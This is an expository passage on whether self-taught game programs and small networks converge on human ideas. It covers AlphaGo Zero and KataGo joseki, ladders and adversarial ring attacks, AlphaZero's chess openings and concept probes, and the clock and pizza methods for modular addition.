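In step 2, the search follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions that the move has led to. The other is a bonus for moves that the network recommends but the search has not tried much. For a single move, the bonus is *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the number that have tried any move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *c* is 1.5 and that an invented position has only two possible moves:

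| Move | Network's probability | Simulations so far | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The network gives A a much higher probability than B, but the next simulation will try B. If the average values stay the same, B will end up with about 1,340 of the 1,600 simulations, or 84 percent. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 10 percent towards 84 percent, and the next search starts from this better estimate. The program can therefore stop favouring a move without any outside example of a better one.

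The search makes the program much stronger. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games. An earlier run of only three days and 4.9 million games produced a program that won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

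Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that they had built into the program, and none of it favors a particular joseki. The program had the rules and a scoring method. Its network processed the board as a grid, much as an image-recognition network processes a picture, and the training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. The researchers let the program fill in its own eyes, which earlier programs were barred from doing because it is nearly always a terrible move. They tuned the search settings to make the program stronger in self-play rather than more like a human player.

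### Which joseki it found and which it kept

DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The paper supports this with a timeline showing when five joseki that professionals commonly play first appeared in self-play. They include the well-known and complicated small avalanche and simpler sequences such as "attach and draw back".

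A joseki's first appearance is weak evidence. The program's move choices included deliberate randomness, and over 4.9 million games, each with four corners, short sequences of reasonable moves will sometimes appear by luck. The five joseki were also rare. The scales on the paper's graphs stop at 0.4 percent for the most common and at 1 in 40,000 for the rarest. Players' dictionaries contain thousands of joseki, but Silver and colleagues report only the matches and do not say how many others they looked for without success.

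The sequences that the program played most often are better evidence. After 10 hours of training, the most frequent was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in a form that professionals also play. The program later found a new variation of this joseki and played that more often. It kept the invasion but replaced the human continuation, which suggests that the invasion is closer to being forced than the moves that follow it.

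Silver and colleagues made a broader comparison using a collection of professional games. They checked how often the move the network rated most probable matched the professional's. They did the same for a second network of the same design that had learned to predict moves from amateur games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Self-taught, three-day run | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40-day run | 51.3% |
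| Trained on human games | 54.3% |

Silver and colleagues emphasised the difference between the two kinds of network. The human-trained one was better at predicting human moves, yet the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours, so they suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy. But the self-taught network's choices also matched professionals' moves surprisingly often. Professionals often disagree with each other, so no network could predict all their moves, and even the one trained on human games predicted only 54.3 percent. The self-taught network from the three-day run reached about nine-tenths of that figure without seeing a human game.

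This comparison avoids the selection problem because it counts every move, not just the famous ones. It still doesn't show that the program shares human ideas about strategy. Many moves in Go are obvious replies to a threat, and a program could match people on all of those and still differ wherever there is a real choice.

### Running the experiment again

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero, but other developers built their own versions of it and of its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) described Facebook's version, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Volunteers donated computing time to another version, the public project Leela Zero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which started from random play. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors,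 it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had trained on 2,000.

ELF OpenGo chose the same moves as human players about as often as AlphaGo Zero did. Tian and colleagues compared its choices with the moves in 1,000 professional games and found that about 46 percent matched. AlphaGo Zero's figure was 49 percent, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the tests used different games. ELF OpenGo's match rate reached that level after only about 8 percent of the training and then stopped rising, even though the program kept getting stronger. So it seems to have learned early what it shares with professionals, and to have made its later progress in some other way.

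Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo also often play AlphaGo Zero's best-known novelty, an early 3-3 invasion. Professionals had long known the invasion but usually saved it for later, because playing it early gave the opponent a strong wall while the centre was still open. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, also invaded early. This DeepMind program used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games, so programs arrived at the move both with and without human examples. The agreement is well known, but no one seems to have counted how often each program plays the move at each stage of training.

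These programs are far from independent. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes ELF OpenGo and Leela as reimplementations of DeepMind's programs. Tian and colleagues copied most of AlphaZero's training settings because they wanted to reproduce it. Wu mentions that Leela Zero also trained on data from ELF, so those two aren't separate runs. KataGo differs more. It learned on boards of several sizes and under varying rules, and it had to predict the final score and the owner of each point as well as the winner. It also received extra information about the position, such as which stones a ladder could capture. But it has the same basic loop of network, search and self-play. Agreement among the three is stronger evidence than agreement among three seeds of one program, but much weaker than agreement among three unrelated learners.

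### Ladders

Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many ideas that people find harder.

Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions. Its handling of them improved and got worse again several times during training, and it was still making mistakes near the end. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. In games against professionals, the program's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly because it had misjudged a ladder or made some other mistake, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage and lost.

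Two features of the design probably explain this. The first is that the network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a ladder can depend on a stone at the opposite corner. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorises particular ladders and never learns the general pattern. The second is that the search samples its moves, so a long sequence is unlikely to come out right even if each correct move is likely (Facebook AI, 2019). A search that picks the right move 95 percent of the time will get 30 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. A person sees that each move forces the next and looks straight to the end of the diagonal.

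This is a problem for Minsky's claim that every growing mind meets the same simple ideas first. A ladder is simple for a person who can follow a line across the board, but complicated for a network that processes small neighbourhoods. Rescher's view that an inquirer's make-up influences what it learns fits this case better. The ladder results also show that a program can beat the best human players without fully mastering an idea that every club player knows. A strong player has to find the right move in most of the ladders that matter, and the general rule is only one way to find it.

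### An error that the programs share

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

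The adversary won by placing a group of stones and letting KataGo surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounded the ring from the outside and gradually filled its liberties. KataGo treated the ring as safe and played elsewhere until it was too late, although a human player could easily have saved the stones. One suspected cause is that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, which goes wrong when the stones form a ring.

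Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. It won only a few percent of those games, but it had learned to exploit KataGo's particular way of playing, so the other programs could still have been vulnerable. People could use the technique more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help, and he also beat Leela Zero.

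KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: training KataGo against a series of new adversaries, and replacing its network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of the repairs worked against the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three systems, mostly with other versions of the ring. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the network's layout isn't the only cause of the weakness.

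Self-play may be part of the problem. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that a program learning a game without dice might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works well against itself. Neither side in ordinary self-play has much reason to build a large ring and attack it, so the games rarely expose the program's mistake. Any program that learns in the same way is likely to have the same weakness.

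The ring weakness is a shared error of the kind Merton noted among scientists. It gives more reason to doubt the programs' shared judgments in rare positions than to doubt the early 3-3 invasion. Corner openings occur in every game, so a self-play opponent would have had millions of chances to punish the invasion if it were a blunder.

### How human play changed after 2016

People who had never seen these programs provide a more independent comparison. Facebook AI used ELF OpenGo to analyse 87,000 human games from 1700 to 2018 and found that players' moves tended to match the program's choices more often over the centuries. Players before 2016 could not have learned from a program like this, so as they improved, they were moving towards moves that it would later find by itself. This is better evidence of convergence than the similarity between ELF OpenGo and KataGo, because the people and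 the program had little in common except the game. The trend is not uniform. Over his career, Honinbo Shusaku, perhaps the most famous player of the nineteenth century, moved away from the program's choices in the opening but closer to them in the middle game.

The agreement jumped in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match against Lee. Facebook AI took this as a sign that strong programs had improved human play, but warned that there could be another reason. Few professionals had their own strong program that year, so any early influence must have come mostly from the games DeepMind published. By 2019, according to a Korea Baduk Association official, almost every competitive professional in Korea was analysing games with ELF OpenGo.

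Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion hypothetical game patterns and estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning, compared with the alternatives. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

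Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. But direct copying could produce much of the same pattern, because a copied move is new in human play and usually gets a high score from another program. The method therefore can't fully separate better play from more machine-like play. This hardly matters for human players, since imitating a stronger player is a good way to improve.

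If a new self-taught program chooses the same move as today's professionals, the program may have found what the game requires, or the professionals may have learned the move from an earlier program of the same design. Backgammon experts likewise stopped being an independent comparison once they adopted TD-Gammon's openings. A fair test in Go has to use older games, such as those from 2011 to 2015 that Tian and colleagues used.

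## Chess: how AlphaZero took up and dropped human openings

The oldest recorded game of modern chess dates from 1475, so researchers can compare a self-taught program's play with more than five centuries of human games. AlphaZero learned chess with nearly the same self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random noise in move choice. They gave the program the rules, a network shaped like the board and a limit on game length, but no advice about good play.

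AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading program that rated positions using features designed by human experts. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Players name each square by a letter from a to h for its column, counted from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8 for its row, counted from White's side. The move e4 puts a pawn on e4, and Nf3 puts a knight on f3. Each player has 20 possible first moves. An *opening* is a named sequence of early moves. In the French Defence, for example, White starts with e4 and Black replies with e6.

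### The twelve human favourites

Silver and colleagues plotted how often AlphaZero, during training, played each of the 12 openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. They reported that AlphaZero discovered all 12 independently and played them frequently. The English Opening and the Queen's Gambit were still common late in training, while the French Defence became popular early and then faded.

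As with the joseki in Go, finding an opening means little. Two players choosing moves at random would start a French Defence in one game out of 400, or about 110,000 times in 44 million games. It matters more whether AlphaZero kept playing an opening once it could play well. Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings. AlphaZero won every match convincingly, so it could still play the openings it had mostly dropped.

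The table covers only 12 openings, all chosen from human favourites, so it can't show whether AlphaZero often played an opening that people neglected. Finding such an opening would require listing the ones AlphaZero played most and checking how often people play them.

### First moves in training and in history

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained the program several times from different random seeds, for a million steps each, where a step is one adjustment of the network's weights. At intervals, they recorded the probability the network gave each move before any search.

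For roughly the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's network rated all of White's second moves after e4 and e5 about equally. It then quickly raised the probabilities of both Nf3 and d4, but soon dropped d4 and settled on Nf3. Human masters also prefer Nf3, because after d4 Black can take the pawn, and if White's queen takes back, Black can gain time by attacking it with a knight.

Black's replies to e4 changed just as fast. People mostly answer with the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 or e6. An untrained network gives these four a combined probability of 20 percent, since they are 4 of the 20 possible replies. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share rose to 80 percent.

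McGrath and colleagues compared how varied first moves were in AlphaZero's play and in human history. They measured this variety by its *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each move and the sum covers all the moves. Entropy is zero if a player always makes the same move and highest if all moves are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

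| White's first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, three trained runs | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and then narrowed its choice. Early human players opened almost exclusively with e4, and d4, c4 and Nf3 gradually came into use as well. McGrath and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero does not repeat the human history of opening play.

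The two starting points are not comparable, however. An untrained network can't play at all, whereas the earliest recorded games come from people who already played well and had learned from each other. If human players ever went through a stage of trying everything, there is no record of it. The early human figure also rests on only 135 games. AlphaZero's training included deliberate noise, which keeps some probability on every move and makes its final choice look broader than it otherwise would. The figures are therefore good evidence that people and AlphaZero took different routes, but weaker evidence about where each ended up. Both came to rate e4 and d4 as good first moves.

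### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings still in use. White plays e4, Nf3 and then moves a bishop to b5, while Black plays e5 and moves a knight to c6. For a long time, most players thought Black's best reply was the pawn move a6. In the main alternative, the Berlin Defence, Black moves the other knight to f6. Players considered this slightly worse until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, showed its value at the highest level.

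McGrath and colleagues looked at what four separately trained versions of AlphaZero would play here:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The four runs differed only in their seeds, yet two strongly favoured the Berlin and two strongly favoured a6. With so few runs, the true share that would choose the Berlin could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. But the split shows that even nearly identical learners don't always settle on the same reply. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* concluded that there is no "unique" good chess player.

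The runs could settle on different moves without any of them being wrong. With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so moves that lead to the same result are equally good. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that the starting position is a draw. If so, every first move that keeps the draw is equally good for a perfect player, and the rules don't favor any one of them. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the Berlin and a6, so they didn't find the split surprising.

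The training method can produce a probability of 92.8 percent from a tiny difference between the estimates for the replies because, as in Go, each round of search and training can strengthen a small preference. If two runs estimated the replies as almost equal but ranked them in a different order, they could end up strongly favoring different replies.

Openings are therefore a weak test of whether capable learners reach the same ideas. Two learners may choose different openings yet agree completely about which moves are sound. A shared choice is more informative when the alternatives were bad, as d4 was on White's second move, than when several were good. Human players' long preference for a6 over the Berlin now looks mostly like custom.

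### What the pieces are worth

Piece values are a better test because self-play should correct serious mistakes about them. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. These numbers aren't part of the rules, and nobody gave them to AlphaZero, but a player who regularly exchanges a queen for a knight will usually lose.

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's rating of a position, *v*, from the difference in piece counts alone. Their formula was *v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*). Each *d* is one player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, each *w* is the weight of that piece, and *b* is a constant. The tanh function limits the result to the range from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. They chose the weights that made the formula best match the network's ratings of 100,000 positions. After AlphaZero had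 trained for about 128,000 steps, the weights had moved close to the conventional piece values.

The rules explain much of this agreement. On an empty board, a rook can reach 14 squares from any position, while a bishop averages 8.75 and a knight 5.25. A queen combines the moves of a rook and a bishop, so it averages 22.75. Ranking the pieces by these numbers gives nearly the same order as the human values, though not the same ratios. It is hard to see how a strong player could rank the pieces in a very different order, so their rough values are a good candidate for a forced idea.

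McGrath and colleagues chose a formula in which each kind of piece has one fixed value, so it had to produce five numbers. Any program that judged these positions accurately would probably have given similar ones, because the side with an extra queen usually wins. The result therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero adds up points as a beginner does. AlphaZero and human players agree on the average value of each piece, but they may evaluate a particular position in quite different ways.

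Kramnik, who was one of the paper's authors, saw the effect of learning these values in AlphaZero's games. He studied 100 games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions, before seeing the other results:

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps.** The earlier version had only a crude sense of what pieces were worth. It made bad exchanges and lost, while the later version judged material well.
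- **32,000 against 64,000 steps.** The main difference was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
- **64,000 against 128,000 steps.** The later version was much better at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended successfully and won with the extra material.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar order when they predicted the network's ratings from broader features. Material became important at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and piece mobility from about 32,000. Human beginners also learn about material first. This order makes sense for any learner, since judging whether to give up a rook for an attack is hard without knowing the rook's value.

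Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before long-term planning. McGrath and colleagues tested this by starting games from ten tactical and ten quieter openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by an estimated 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quieter ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. They called this circumstantial evidence, but it is weak. If AlphaZero learned planning later, its gains in the quieter games should at some point have exceeded those in the tactical games, and they had not by 128,000 steps.

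### Reading human concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues used *linear probes* to study how AlphaZero chooses moves and rates positions. At each of 20 layers, the network turns a position into 16,384 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the total matched a human concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and then tested the probe on other positions. A probe does little calculation itself, so if it works, the network has probably already done most of the calculation.

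"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used probes to look for 93 Stockfish features and 116 custom ones in AlphaZero's network. For concepts with a range of values, it scored the probes with *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers, to check that the results reflected something the network had computed.

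Many concepts became detectable in the network at around 32,000 training steps, often just as the openings were also changing quickly. The probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score of a position early on, but from 64,000 steps they predicted it with an *r*² above 0.75 in the tenth layer and later ones. They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately with each layer. A second training run with another seed gave very similar results, so runs that differed on the Ruy Lopez may still have represented the board in much the same way.

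Some human concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from AlphaZero's network. DeepMind (2018) had listed pawn structure among the human ideas that AlphaZero discovered for itself, but the probe results only weakly support this. The probes may have missed it because McGrath and colleagues limited how many of the network's numbers each probe could use, and information about pawns tends to be spread across the board.

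A successful probe does not prove that the network has the human concept. McGrath and colleagues warned that the probe might instead detect something that usually accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for instance, might measure how many enemy pieces are near the king. The network may also contain information that it never uses to choose a move. No particular value of *r*² guarantees that a concept is present.

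AlphaZero and Stockfish can evaluate a position differently for good reasons. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out an unfinished exchange of queens because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through it, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

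In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later tested whether the network uses these concepts. They found directions in its activations that corresponded to strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles. When they shifted the activations slightly along one of these directions, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The directions that best identified their theme in new positions had the largest effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the information changes the move.

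### Searching for ideas that people lacked

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has thought of, so it has the same blind spot as the list of 12 openings. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human play. Their method had four steps:

1. **Find difficult positions.** They compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 Elo points above the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves.
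2. **Find a direction.** In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a set of weights that gave the preferred line a score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. Among the sets that did this, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the idea, and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new examples. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
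4. **Check that it is new.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept an idea only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that remained.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both checks. Schut and colleagues also reported that AlphaZero's games produced more independent patterns in the network than human games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one late layer). They took this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

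The difference is only about 5 percent, and it measures how varied the positions are as AlphaZero's network represents them, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky for a human. The fourth step has the same limitation. Schut and colleagues found that many of the ideas combined familiar concepts in unusual ways.

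In one position, most players would develop a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Strong players know this trick, which works because the pawn move leaves a weakness near Black's king, but the plan behind it seemed new. In one line that the search considered, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then keeps developing the other pieces. This sacrifice works only because of the weakness near Black's king. AlphaZero can therefore give a queen the same average value as people do and still sacrifice it in positions where most players wouldn't consider doing so.

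### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

To test whether people could learn these ideas, Schut and colleagues recruited four leading grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

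The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but one of them solved only one more puzzle than before. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a total difference this large in about one in 40 studies. The answers weren't fully independent, though, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned something general, such as to expect quiet and unnatural-looking moves, rather than the particular ideas.

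Learning sometimes failed as well. One idea was to give up material for space and active pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lesson. Afterwards, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in another such puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues also noticed that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

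If the grandmasters, some of the best players in the world, did learn the ideas from a few examples, then difficulty doesn't explain why the ideas were still uncommon after centuries of play. This counts against the view that every capable community of players will reach the same ideas within a few centuries. It is compatible with the weaker claim that people would have reached them eventually.

Schut and colleagues suggest that human habits are part of the explanation. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules influence which moves they later consider. AlphaZero was never taught these rules. It also trained against an opponent as strong as itself and had no reason to win quickly. People get tired, play against the clock and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often choose a safe move over the best one. A grandmaster with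 five minutes left may understand a complicated winning attempt and still avoid it.

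## Modular addition: whether networks with the same answers use the same method

Researchers use probes to look for single concepts in AlphaZero's network, but nobody has traced its whole calculation. They have come much closer to doing this with small networks that learn one arithmetic task, which can be retrained hundreds of times.

### Adding on a clock

*Modular addition* works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The sum of *a* and *b* modulo *n* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *n*, where *n* is called the *modulus*.

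In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind chatbots) to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the input format contained no hints about how to add.

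The network soon got every training sum right but failed on unseen sums, because it had only memorised the examples. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the unseen ones right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. In these experiments it happened only when training included some limit on the network, such as a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours a general method because that needs smaller weights than memorising the examples does. Minsky also assumed that limited resources push learners towards simple processes, but here the researchers imposed the limit.

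### Adding angles

Most people would add 8 and 6 on a clock by getting 14 and taking away 12. Nanda and colleagues found that their network instead places the numbers on circles, adds their angles, and scores each possible answer by how well its angle fits the sum.

The same calculation works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine:

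- cos 240° = −0.5 and sin 240° = −0.866
- cos 180° = −1 and sin 180° = 0

Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

These correspond to 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score 0.87, so a small error could change the result.

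A second circle solves this problem. Suppose that each step from one number to the next is now 150°. The number 8 is then at 120° (after three full turns), 6 is at 180°, and their sum is at 300°, which is also where 2 is. Adding the scores from both circles gives:

| Possible answer | Score, 30° steps | Score, 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
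| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13, because it is the only one where both waves peak. The network for modulus 113 used five circles. An answer off by 8 scored 0.998 on one of them but −0.990 on another.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five circles made the network perform much worse. When they removed everything except the five circles from its output, its error on unseen sums fell by 70 percent. These results are stronger evidence for the account than a successful probe would be.

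Mathematicians have long used rotations to describe clock arithmetic, and Fourier analysis breaks signals into waves of this kind. The network therefore rediscovered some human mathematics, but not the method people normally use for these sums.

### The same method on different circles

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different seeds, and all four used the same method but with different circles. A circle's *frequency* is the number of full turns it takes to count through all 113 numbers, and there are 56 possible frequencies.

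| Training run | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five runs. Nothing in the problem makes one frequency better than another. If *a* + *b* = *c* modulo 113, then 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c*, so doubling every number keeps all the sums correct while turning one frequency's circle into another's. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any of the 56 circles into any other.

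Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the same pattern holds for other problems. They used *groups*, collections of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, as do the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Given two operations, the network had to name the single operation with the same effect as doing both.

Their proposed method replaces each operation with a *matrix*, a square table of numbers, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call a suitable set of matrices a *representation* of the group. For clock arithmetic, the matrices describe rotations, so the method of adding angles is a special case.

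Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using two network designs, seven groups and four seeds for each combination. They concluded that all 56 used this method, but with representations that varied from seed to seed. In 50 further runs on the five-card problem, most networks learned two representations, typically the same pair, but some learned others or more than two. One of the six available representations never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues called these results evidence for "weak universality", in which the general method recurs, and against "strong universality", in which the particular components recur too.

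The researchers had expected networks to prefer simple representations. The simplest, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, consistently appeared first. After that, simplicity only roughly predicted what networks learned, and they often learned representations with larger matrices. These results give limited support to Minsky's idea that every learner encounters the simplest processes first.

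### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the general method may depend on a network's design. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and reported two methods. They called the one that adds angles the Clock and the other the Pizza.

The Pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 12 and 2 or 3 and 11, have midpoints in the direction of 1, directly opposite 7. All these midpoints are on the line between 1 and 7, so the network can recognise the answer 2 by that line. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

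This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The score on one circle is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

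where *w* is the angle of one step and *c* is the possible answer. The Clock score is the second part alone. For 8 and 6 on an ordinary clock, the extra factor is 0.87, but for 8 and 1 it is only 0.26. Several circles together make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a Pizza network's circles, it got 33 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91 percent.

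The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. An ordinary network layer can't do this directly, because it multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. A transformer can do it with its *attention* mechanism, which uses the input itself to set how much each part of the input counts. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily produce.

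Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use. Networks with little attention mostly used the Pizza method, and those with more used the Clock method, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher level of attention. Networks using either method reached perfect accuracy. If this account is right, the problem allows at least two good methods, and the network's design largely determines which one it learns.

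The comparison included only networks that passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks passed, as did between 6 and 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists their paper among studies that show the circle to be a "robust empirical regularity". Some of the excluded networks may have had imperfect circles, but the evidence for the circle is weaker if researchers count only the networks that passed.

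### One method at a higher level

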